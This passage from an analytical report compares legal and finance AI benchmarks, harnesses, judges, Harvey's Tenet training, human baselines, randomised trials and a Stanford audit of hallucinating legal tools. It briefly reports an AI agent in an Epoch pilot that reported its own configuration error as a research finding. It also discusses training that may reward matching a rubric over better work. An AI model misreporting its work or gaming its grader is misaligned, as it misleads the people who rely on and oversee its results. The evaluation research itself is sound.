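| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 | 9.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 | 12.6% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 | 14.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 | 8.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 | 15.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 | 11.5% |
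| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 | 6.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 | 5.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 | 2.4% |

Muse Wonder scores 7.5 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on one of the two leaderboards and 5 points lower on the other, so a firm choosing between them would favor a different model depending on which leaderboard it used.

The hallucination check seems to explain most of this. If a model makes an average of h material hallucinations per task, and they fall at random across its good and bad drafts, the share of drafts with none is e⁻ʰ. The last column shows the Vals AI score multiplied by that share. For seven of the nine models, the result is within two points of the Artificial Analysis score. The four OpenAI models rarely hallucinate, and their average score is 10.4% on both leaderboards, so the other differences between the two tests roughly cancel out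 for them.

The exceptions are Qwen 4 Max, which scored about five points lower than the adjustment predicts, and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored about five points higher. Something else in the software, settings or grading must have affected their scores, unless their hallucinations were far from random or chance played a large part.

### Tools, files and judges

Vals AI runs Harvey's harness with some fixes. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, and lists the main differences from Harvey's set-up in its methodology.

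| | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Six, for reading, writing, editing and searching files and running commands | One for running code, plus an image viewer |
| Help with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files | Three "skills" (instructions and scripts) | None |
| Limit on length | Compacts earlier material when the context is full | The same, with a maximum of 200 turns |
| Filenames | Harvey's best-effort matching | Exact match required |
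| Judges | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 |

The number of tools probably has little effect on scores, because Vals AI found that agents use just two of the six, the ones for running commands and reading files, for 93% of their calls. The skills are more likely to make scores differ, because an agent without them has to write its own code to produce a properly formatted Word document. But nobody has published a comparison of the same models on LAB with and without the skills.

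Length limits could lower some models' scores more than others'. In Harvey's original harness, an agent that filled its context failed the task, a problem both testers have removed. Artificial Analysis still gives zero to a run that reaches 200 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 161 turns per task in the company's July test, according to its launch article, so a 200-turn limit would probably cut off some of that model's runs, though the effect on its score is unknown.

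Qwen 4 Max met 95.7% of the criteria on Vals AI's test and 91.2% on the other. It more likely lost a few criteria on many tasks than all the criteria on a few, which suggests that the difference came from the judges or from the quality of documents made without the skills. Hugging Face's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that a misnamed file can make an agent fail a whole task, and five or six such failures would account for Qwen's difference in criteria met. But losing six of the 120 tasks at random would lower its all-pass rate only from 14.8% to about 14.1%, and Qwen scored 9.4%.

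In finance, Dücker and colleagues found that one change of judge lowered the score of identical work by ten points. Changing the judge may have a similar effect on LAB, but no tester has published scores from both Artificial Analysis's and Harvey's judges for the same drafts. Artificial Analysis also gives its judges the full instructions, while Harvey gives its judge only the task's title.

A model's effort setting affects its score. On Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1% at medium effort and 15.0% at maximum, and the cost per task rose from $2.49 to $6.35. The effort setting doesn't explain Claude Fable 5.2's low score on Vals AI's test, because the model reached 6.4% at medium effort even with the hallucination check.

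Safety refusals don't explain it either. Anthropic's filters block some prompts to the Fable models, and testers can either let an older Claude model answer or count the task as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers differed in which option they chose. The choice hardly affects scores in law. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting tasks answered with an older model's help as failures lowered Fable 5.1's LAB score from 6.67% to 5.83%, a difference of one task. Its score on Legal Research Bench fell from 55.29% to 54.33%.

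### Deleted clauses that judges couldn't see

The bug that hid tracked changes from LAB's judges was in Harvey's public code, so it could affect anyone who used that code. Vals AI contributed a fix to the same code.

Anthropic made the same repair in its own version of the test and also recovered documents that had been cut off at a length limit. It estimates that the two fixes raise any model's all-pass rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or about 6 to 12 tasks in the public set it used. This is one of the few published estimates of how much a fault in LAB's software affects scores. The increase is too small to explain the differences between the leaderboards, but about as large as the gap between some neighbouring models.

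Version 1.1 of Vals AI's test also fixes other problems. An agent that stops without submitting its work now gets a reminder instead of a failed run. The judges now receive files that an agent saves using the harness's folder shortcuts, and they can now see comments in Word documents. Vals AI reran every model and warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones.

It also now calculates the share of criteria met by averaging the two judges' pass rates, instead of counting only the criteria that both judges passed. If each judge passes 95% of the criteria but they disagree on 4%, the old method gives 93% and the new one 95% for the same drafts.

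### Two scores for Claude Opus 5

AI companies also publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives two all-pass rates for LAB. The model scored 23.58% on 1,235 public tasks in Anthropic's harness, averaged over five runs, and 11.7% on Harvey's private tasks when Harvey tested it.

Other differences between the tests are at least as likely to explain the gap as contamination, meaning that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Memorised answers should also have raised the share of criteria met, but this was slightly lower on the public tasks (93.7%) than on the private ones (94.1%). The public rubrics have between 23 and 194 criteria, while the private ones now have between 44 and 90. An agent with a 94% chance of meeting each criterion would complete 24% of tasks with 23 criteria, but only 3% of those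 with 55. The median numbers of criteria are almost equal, at 56 and 55, so the short rubrics probably explain only part of the gap. Anthropic also used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is LAB's default.

Other testers' scores for the models of mid-2026 were closer together. Harvey scored Fable 5 at 13.3% when it began offering the model to customers (Harvey, 2026) and later scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 2.5% (Harvey, 2026). The figures for Opus 4.8 include Harvey's own, quoted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Launches With Legal AI Breakthroughs* (Dicki, 2026). *Harvey LAB*, a leaderboard from Mercor, which supplies experts and data for AI training, adds a third set but gives no details of the tasks or harness.

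| Model | Harvey | Artificial Analysis (July version) | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.3% | 14.2% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.7% | – | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5% | – | 2.7% |

All three scores for Fable 5 are close, even though Artificial Analysis used a different harness, no skills and a single Gemini judge. The testers disagree on whether Fable 5 or Opus 5 is better, but Harvey's scores for the two models differ by only two tasks, so its ranking could be due to chance.

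System cards can also report a different measure from other tests. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on long professional documents. Artificial Analysis reports the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion, but Anthropic reports the share of criteria met, which was 83.4% for Opus 5 without tools. Anthropic also replaced the original Gemini judge with Claude Opus 4.7. Companies have an interest in high scores for their own models, but some departures from the standard test lower them. Anthropic's earlier published scores were too low because a bug in its harness cut off PDFs longer than 100 pages.

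### APEX-Agents in another harness

The LAB comparisons change several things at once. Harvey's reruns of Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark are more informative because Harvey changed the harness but kept the official grader. Mercor's harness gives the agent its files and applications through separate tool servers. Harvey instead let agents work on the files directly from a command line.

On the corporate-law tasks, Harvey found that switching from Mercor's harness to its own raised Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and Kimi K3's by 8.7, from its published 58.8% to 67.5%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. Kimi K3 therefore gained 12.9 points relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. A shift of that size can change the ranking of models even when the tasks and the judge stay the same. The reason may be that some models had more practice with a command line in training, but Harvey doesn't test that.

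Artificial Analysis runs a third version with 452 of the 480 tasks. Its agents start with a small set of tools and must find and add any others they need, so the score also depends on how well a model manages its tools.

A law firm rarely buys a model in the same harness that a benchmark used to test it. If the firm uses an agent from a legal software company, that agent may score several points higher or lower than the same model did in the benchmark's harness.

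### How Harvey trained Tenet

Training on similar tasks can change scores even more than a new harness. Harvey made Tenet by training Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further, on about 1,750 environments. These environments had the same structure as LAB tasks and averaged about 50 criteria each.

The model attempts a task eight times, and an LLM judge, Kimi K2.6, grades the attempts. The reward depends mainly on the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved. Harvey then compares each attempt with the other seven:

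Advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the spread of rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of actions from attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. A small adjustment favours shorter documents. The main run used about 150 high-end graphics processors for two months.

Suppose Tenet practised on the Marlow assignment, and one of its eight memos got the best score. Tenet might have earned that score by reading the lease's definitions and finding that the landlord must consent, or by putting every date in a table and giving every risk a severity rating, as the rubric's author wanted. Training reinforces both habits, because the reward doesn't distinguish better legal work from a better match to the rubric.

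### What Tenet gained

Tenet completed almost twice as many private LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, or about 11 tasks, which implies a rise from roughly 10% to 19%. However, Harvey took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI but ran the Tenet test itself, in a harness with an extra tool for declaring the work finished. Vals AI later added a similar tool in version 1.1, along with its other repairs and Harvey's corrections to the tasks. Kimi K3 scored 12.9% on that version. If Harvey used a Kimi K3 score from the earlier version, as seems likely, up to about a third of the gain may come from those changes rather than the training.

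Harvey describes Tenet's one-task gain on the private contract tasks as an improvement of 20%, which means six tasks instead of five.

Harvey also reports substantial gains on two benchmarks that Tenet had not seen, the corporate-law part of APEX-Agents and Crosby's Redline Bench. The APEX-Agents comparison needs the same caution as the LAB one, because Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but used Mercor's published scores for the other models in its main comparison. Harvey's harness alone raised Kimi K3's score by 8.7 points, from 58.8% to 67.5%, so the fair baseline for Tenet is the higher figure, which Harvey does disclose. Mercor also helped build and check Tenet's training data. The APEX-Agents tasks may have been new to Tenet, but the experts who worked on the benchmark and those who worked on the training data could well have shared ideas about what a good answer contains.

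In contrast, training barely changed Tenet's score on PRBench's hard set of 250 questions, which need no files. Tenet met 36.0% of the criteria before training and 36.8% after, a difference that Harvey says isn't statistically significant.

### Better work or a better match to the rubric

The PRBench result is evidence against the idea that Tenet merely learned to please LLM judges that grade with rubrics. PRBench also uses expert-written criteria and an LLM judge, so a model that had learned only that should have gained there too. Tenet gained instead on tasks that involve searching files and producing documents. It probably got better at working with files, while its reasoning about hard legal questions stayed about the same.

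Harvey attributes the LAB gains to more detail and better citations. Both can help a lawyer, but LAB's criteria also reward them, and a style suited to long memos might not help in PRBench's conversations. The null result on PRBench therefore doesn't show whether the gains reflect better legal work or only a closer fit to LAB's criteria.

A due diligence experiment gives clearer evidence that training can improve how an agent works. Harvey put another open model, GLM-5.2, in a harness where a main agent keeps the whole data room in a programming environment and gives parts of it to other agents to read. Before training, the system met 46.1% of the criteria, compared with 43.8% for the best baseline. After training, it met 60.1% in the same harness. Harvey found that the untrained agent delegated too little of the reading, and that training largely corrected this. The trained agent read more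 of the data room, which improves due diligence regardless of the rubric.

In Harvey's experiment with its invented law firm, a small model processed the firm's files before the test and stored information from them partly in its own parameters. This would be contamination on an ordinary benchmark, but here it is close to the intended use, because a firm might want a model that already has information about its past matters. However, the score doesn't measure how well the model would do at a firm whose files it had never processed.

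It would also help if lawyers compared Tenet's drafts with Kimi K3's without knowing which model wrote them, and if Artificial Analysis checked both for invented facts. The second test matters because the reward Harvey describes doesn't penalize invented facts, so training could encourage them.

### A vendor that writes the test

Harvey wrote LAB, trains models on tasks of the same design, and sells legal agents to law firms. LawNext reported that Harvey was valued at $11 billion when it released the benchmark. Harvey says openly in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) that it built LAB "to evaluate and improve" agents. Training on a public benchmark may well improve legal agents, but the benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as more of them are trained on it.

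Keeping the tasks private stops a model from memorising the answers, but Harvey still knows better than any competitor what its rubrics reward, and it can produce as many similar tasks as it likes. A high LAB score for Tenet would be weaker evidence about ordinary legal work than the same score for a model never trained on the format. Tenet isn't on Vals AI's November leaderboard or in the top fifteen on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, so outsiders have not yet confirmed Harvey's figure there.

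Reports can also make a model look better by choosing a favourable measure. In June, an earlier model that Harvey trained with the company Applied Compute raised the share of LAB criteria met from 85.3% to 91.3%. *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026) ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 by this measure, although LAB's official measure is the all-pass rate.

Harvey also sells access to the models it ranks, but so far this doesn't seem to have made it hide poor results. It published GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 2.5% in the announcement that offered the model to customers, though it gave the model's 92.7% on BigLaw Bench first. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quoted Niko Grupen, LAB's lead author, praising the new model as a significant improvement on complex legal tasks. The model's leaderboard scores of 7.1% and 8.6% support the praise, but it still left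 more than nine tasks in ten incomplete.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis don't sell legal agents, which makes them better placed to run the test. They still depend on Harvey for the tasks and rubrics, and Artificial Analysis developed its current version of the test with Harvey. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), published by Vals AI's investor, the venture capital firm a16z, calls the company an "independent scorekeeper" and compares it to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P. That comparison isn't fully reassuring, because those agencies are paid by the companies whose debt they rate, and Vals AI also earns money from companies whose products it ranks, by licensing test questions to AI developers. a16z's stronger argument is that Vals AI keeps its test sets private and limits the number of runs, which makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model until its score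 rises.

### Perfect scores on public questions

These limits don't apply to vendors who run a benchmark themselves. In June 2026, Andrew Grosser, founder of the AI spreadsheet Sourcetable, claimed that it had a perfect score on Vals AI's finance benchmark, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.5 (Grosser, 2026, *We Scored 100% on the Finance Benchmark. Here's What That Actually Means*).

The 67% casts doubt on Grosser's figures because the best score on Vals AI's own leaderboard for the first version of the test in May was 64.37%, from the newer Claude Opus 4.7. An older model is unlikely to have beaten that on the same private questions, so Grosser's figures probably come from a different set of questions or a different way of grading. Vals AI publishes only a small share of its questions. Anyone can study those before testing a product on them, and an agent with web search may find the answers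 online. The second version has 27 public questions, and even a product that answered all of them correctly without preparation could have a true success rate of only about 90%.

A perfect score would also require the product to match every mistaken or disputed reference answer in the set, like the one on Centene's rebates. Grosser presents the 33-point difference as "33% more finance tasks executed correctly", but going from 67 correct answers to 100 is an increase of 49%. A buyer can't check either number without the questions, the product's answers and the grader's verdicts. The best score on the private questions in late November was 69.5%.

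## Blind comparisons with professionals and controlled trials

The leaderboards for LAB, Legal Research Bench and Finance Agent v2 rank AI models against one another. It is unclear whether anyone has had lawyers or analysts do the same tasks under the same all-pass rule, and a human analyst might not get a perfect score on Vals AI's finance questions either. Without a human all-pass rate, readers can see how often an agent fails to meet the full rubric, but not whether an associate would fail less often.

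A lawyer's own completion rate on LAB could be low. If a lawyer had a 98% chance of meeting each of a task's 60 criteria, independently of the others, they would meet all 60 on about 30% of tasks. With a 95% chance, they would do so on about 5%. The leading agent's 27.1% might therefore be close to a careful associate's rate or far below it. The experts' reference answers on APEX-Agents got perfect scores, but they don't show how an associate would score, because an associate never sees the rubric.

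Other studies compare AI with people, though on different tasks and usually with different measures. Some compare an AI product's work with a professional's, and others test whether people work better with AI than without it.

### Lawyers who thought it was an ordinary job

Vals AI measured lawyers directly in an earlier study, the *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025. Eight law firms supplied tasks with ideal answers. Cognia Law, a legal services company, then recruited independent lawyers of average ability with the right skills for each task. The lawyers received the same instructions and documents as the AI products, had two weeks to answer, and believed the work came from an ordinary client.

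An LLM judge marked every answer against a list of checks. Each score is roughly the share of checks the respondent passed, so it is closer to a criterion-pass rate than to an all-pass rate.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
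| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Writing a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Marking changes in a contract | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Researching SEC filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The products did best when the answer was in the documents they were given. Lawyers did better than the products at changing contracts and at multi-step research. The four-point difference in data extraction is within the margins of error.

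The rules favoured the products because vendors could withdraw from any task before publication and the lawyers could not. Harvey withdrew from the research on SEC filings, vLex from the chronologies, and LexisNexis from the entire report after it was written. The published product scores are therefore only those that vendors were willing to have published. Vals AI also had at least one of the vendors as a customer.

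The lawyers' 50.3% score for summaries may reflect the checks as much as the quality of the lawyers' work. A summary that omits a minor point fails a check, even if the partner who requested it would prefer a shorter one.

These results also allow a very rough estimate of a human all-pass rate. The data extraction task had 204 checks for 30 questions, or 6.8 per question. If the lawyers had passed each check independently 71.1% of the time, they would have passed every check on only about 10% of the questions. The real figure was probably higher, because their missed checks probably clustered in a few questions, as the agents' did on LAB. Even so, average lawyers would have had a poor all-pass rate on everyday legal work.

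The products are now almost two years old, so their losses on contracts and SEC filings are weak evidence about current agents. Current agents would probably still win on document questions.

### Which document an expert prefers

In GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, an expert chooses between the AI's work and a professional's without knowing which is which, instead of grading with a checklist. According to Towards AI's newsletter *TAI #183*, the benchmark has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, and professionals with at least 14 years' experience designed them. A typical task takes a person seven to nine hours.

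GPT-4o scored 12.4% on this test. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, matched or beat the professional on more than half of the tasks, about 11 times faster and at less than 1% of the cost. The speed and cost figures don't include the time someone would need to check the work.

A "matches or beats" measure counts ties as well as wins, so a model can score above 50% while losing more often than it wins. For example, if experts preferred the model's work on 30% of tasks, the professional's on 45%, and neither on 25%, the model would score 55%. The score is also an average across occupations from nursing to engineering, so a law firm or a bank can't use it to judge how the model compares with its own staff.

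The choice of tasks affects scores even more. The Remote Labor Index applies almost the same rule to freelance projects, with human evaluators comparing the AI's work with a paid professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the best result so far, from Claude Fable 5, whose work was as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5 is newer than GPT-5.2, yet its share is less than a third of GPT-5.2's on GDPval. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched, but part of the increase may come from better harnesses, which the testers introduced along with the newer models.

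Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys compare answers from its own product, CoCounsel Legal, with reference answers written by experts. Each of the 50 tasks would take a lawyer about six hours. In one, a client sends an antitrust complaint filed against it, and the agent has to research the claims and possible defences and write the client a memo. CoCounsel finished every task in under eight minutes, and Alexander reports that the attorneys judged its answer stronger than the reference on about 19 tasks, or nearly 40%.

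With so few tasks, that share has a margin of error of about 14 points. Alexander doesn't say how many of the other answers were as good as the reference and how many were worse, or whether the attorneys knew which answer came from the product. Thomson Reuters wrote the tasks, built the product and ran the test. Still, if attorneys sometimes prefer an agent's answer to the expert's, some better answers will lose points under a rubric that closely follows the expert's answer.

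These results are all consistent with a low all-pass rate, because an expert can prefer an agent's draft to a professional's even when the agent's draft, like Marlow Memo B, is too incomplete to send. That preference can still help a firm decide whether an associate or an agent should write the first draft.

### Financial reports by people and by agents

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses documents that finance professionals in China had already published as its human baseline. The benchmark has 20 tasks for 20 different jobs; one of the simpler tasks is writing a fund's quarterly report. Three general-purpose agents (Codex, Qoder and Claude Code) each produced the same kind of document, and four LLM judges from different model families scored all the work.

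A rubric based on the professional's own document would make that document win almost automatically, so for the main comparison the team used a rubric drawn from other documents of the same type. The professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100, Codex 70.3, Qoder 70.2 and Claude Code 69.6. Each average has a margin of error of 4.5 to 7 points, so 20 tasks are too few to show that the professionals were really better.

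The professionals had the best score on eight tasks and Claude Code on seven. But Claude Code had the lowest average, so its work was evidently less consistent. The professionals led on structure, accurate data, compliance and presentation, while Qoder led on depth of analysis and disclosing risks.

This shared rubric mainly tests whether a document meets the conventions of its type. It leaves out the criteria specific to the assignment, which on average make up about 35% of a full task rubric. A well-organised report that missed part of the client's request could therefore score well. No finance professional graded the work. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the four judges agreed with one another on 89.5% of verdicts, but practitioners might have disagreed with all of them.

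### A 17-point gap between tied models

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own work and asks whether it would accept the result from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

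Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission, so this result doesn't mean it could automate 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, and reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the write-up might have believed it. Fable 5.1's mistake was easier to see, because its chart contained far too much information, whereas a staff designer had made a simple one.

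Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Dropping tasks that AI can do keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work AI could take over.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch team had noticed in October that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Most benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks, so two models with similar average benchmark scores can differ widely on work that needs judgment.

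Fable 5.2 does not outperform GPT-6.2 Astra on every benchmark, however. It led on Vals AI's finance questions but completed less than half as many LAB tasks as Astra on both leaderboards. Epoch's tasks also reflect one organisation's standards, and its own staff set them.

### Law students with and without AI

In all these comparisons, the AI works alone. Most firms will instead have a person work with it, and randomised trials test that arrangement. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI.

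*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first controlled trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and the graders didn't know who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a later trial by Schwarcz and other researchers, found that two newer tools significantly improved the quality of students' work, a clearer improvement than in the GPT-4 trial. The tools were OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or an email to a client, with two tasks using o1-preview,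 two using Vincent and two without AI. Because every student worked in all three ways, an unusually strong student couldn't give one tool an advantage. Better models are a likely reason for the difference from the GPT-4 trial, but the tasks and students were different too.

The benefit also depends on the kind of help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 206 law students. AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries neither saved time nor improved the work.

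In April 2026, four University of Minnesota professors published a trial of how using AI affects students' own reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI names them as Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz. About 100 students combined several legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. One group did most of this without AI, and the other used AI at key stages.

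In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early did better later, even after they lost access to it, possibly because it had helped them understand the sources better. Using AI to revise a memo was riskier. A benchmark that tests the model alone can't measure either effect.

### Reviewing debt cases in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues tested how well people, an AI assistant, and the two together did the same task. When someone who is sued doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the other side. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests a year for such judgments over unpaid debts, and its attorneys have about four minutes for each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts, and found that 4% had defects serious enough that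 the court should have refused.

Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, checks seven legal requirements. For example, the file must contain evidence of the date of the debtor's last payment, and the company must have sued within four years of that date. For each requirement, the assistant recommends an answer and quotes the passages in the file that support it. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then had up to ten minutes per case, with or without the assistant. Research assistants trained by a lawyer determined the correct answers, with three voting on each point and the majority deciding.

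The table's last column is an estimate. It multiplies the seven published accuracy rates, as if mistakes on different requirements were independent.

| Reviewer | Average accuracy per requirement | Estimated share of cases with all seven right |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% | 42% |
| Assistant alone | 93% | 59% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% | 63% |

A gain of about five points per requirement becomes a gain of about 21 points per case. The students also took 26% less time, roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

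The same calculation works for the research assistants who produced the answer key, because the paper gives their rate of agreement on each requirement. Working alone, one of them would have matched the final key on all seven requirements in about 82% of cases, taking an average of 14 minutes per case. They had training and detailed guidelines, and each one's own vote helped decide the key. Given that result with seven items, we shouldn't expect lawyers to score close to 100% on a LAB rubric with 60 items.

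Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For the last payment date, the key marked 32 of the 204 reviewed cases as defective. Students caught 29 of these without the assistant and 31 with it. The number of sound cases they wrongly rejected fell from about 42 to about 23. The trial shows much less about the worst defects, because there were only 11. Students caught eight of them without the assistant and nine with it.

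Students using the assistant were about one percentage point more accurate on average than the assistant alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They corrected most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on an issue that unaided students got right. In checking whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, the assistant alone was slightly more accurate (93%) than students using it (91%).

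A test of the assistant alone would therefore have predicted the pair's accuracy quite well, probably because finding a date in a 55-page file takes much longer than checking a passage that someone has already found. With the Marlow memo, by contrast, if the agent never mentions the landlord's consent, the reviewer has no quotation to check and has to notice that something is missing.

Court attorneys might gain more or less than the students did. They know the work better, but they have less than half the time per case, and they don't normally work from an explicit checklist like the one in the trial. The court's past decisions suggest there is plenty to gain. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had refused none on those grounds.

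All the models in these trials are old: GPT-4 (March 2023), o1-preview (September 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). GDPval scores rose from 12.4% to over 50% between two models released about a year and a half apart, so current models could give quite different results. It is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable trial with finance professionals.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical work in biology. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had access to a real laboratory. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The study ran from June to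 August 2025, so the AI group mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

The participants worked on five tasks that together simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

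The difference isn't statistically significant, but AI may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but almost everyone failed, with only nine successes in total. At such low success rates, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

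Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

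Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest that written tests may overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Models of that period already outscored experts on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which might have suggested larger gains. But experts write the questions in such tests and use the right technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a bad answer. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Someone new to molecular biology has no quick way to check a DNA sequence, whereas a law student could check the Los Angeles assistant's quotations against the case file in seconds.

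Some of the difficulty was in the physical lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like more easily from video than from text.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. A trial that gave one group much more training with the same models could show how much the users' lack of skill affected the results.

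The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles the participants faced, but would help less with the manual lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models, particularly if developers connect them to tools that automate laboratory work.

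## Errors and safeguards in professional use

Most of what is known about errors in professional use comes from audits of commercial products and lists of mistakes that somebody happened to catch. Researchers who run a trial know the right answers in advance, but a lawyer filing a brief or a bank relying on a valuation usually doesn't, and learns of a mistake only if someone looks for it.

### Stanford's audit of legal research tools

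In early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters told lawyers that their AI research tools had nearly eliminated hallucinations. They credited retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes its answer from the passages found. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they could not later drop any that gave unwelcome results.

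An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. It counted as incomplete if it didn't address the question or gave no sources. The fifth column of the table, which leaves out incomplete answers, is calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers | Average length |
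|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 45–50% | 175 words |

Westlaw's answers were longer, so they had more room for mistakes. If errors were spread evenly over the text, a Lexis answer lengthened to 350 words would contain a hallucination about 31% of the time instead of 21%. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

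Many of the errors involved real cases, so a lawyer who only checked that the cited cases existed would have missed them. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for a rule when the Court had held the opposite. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

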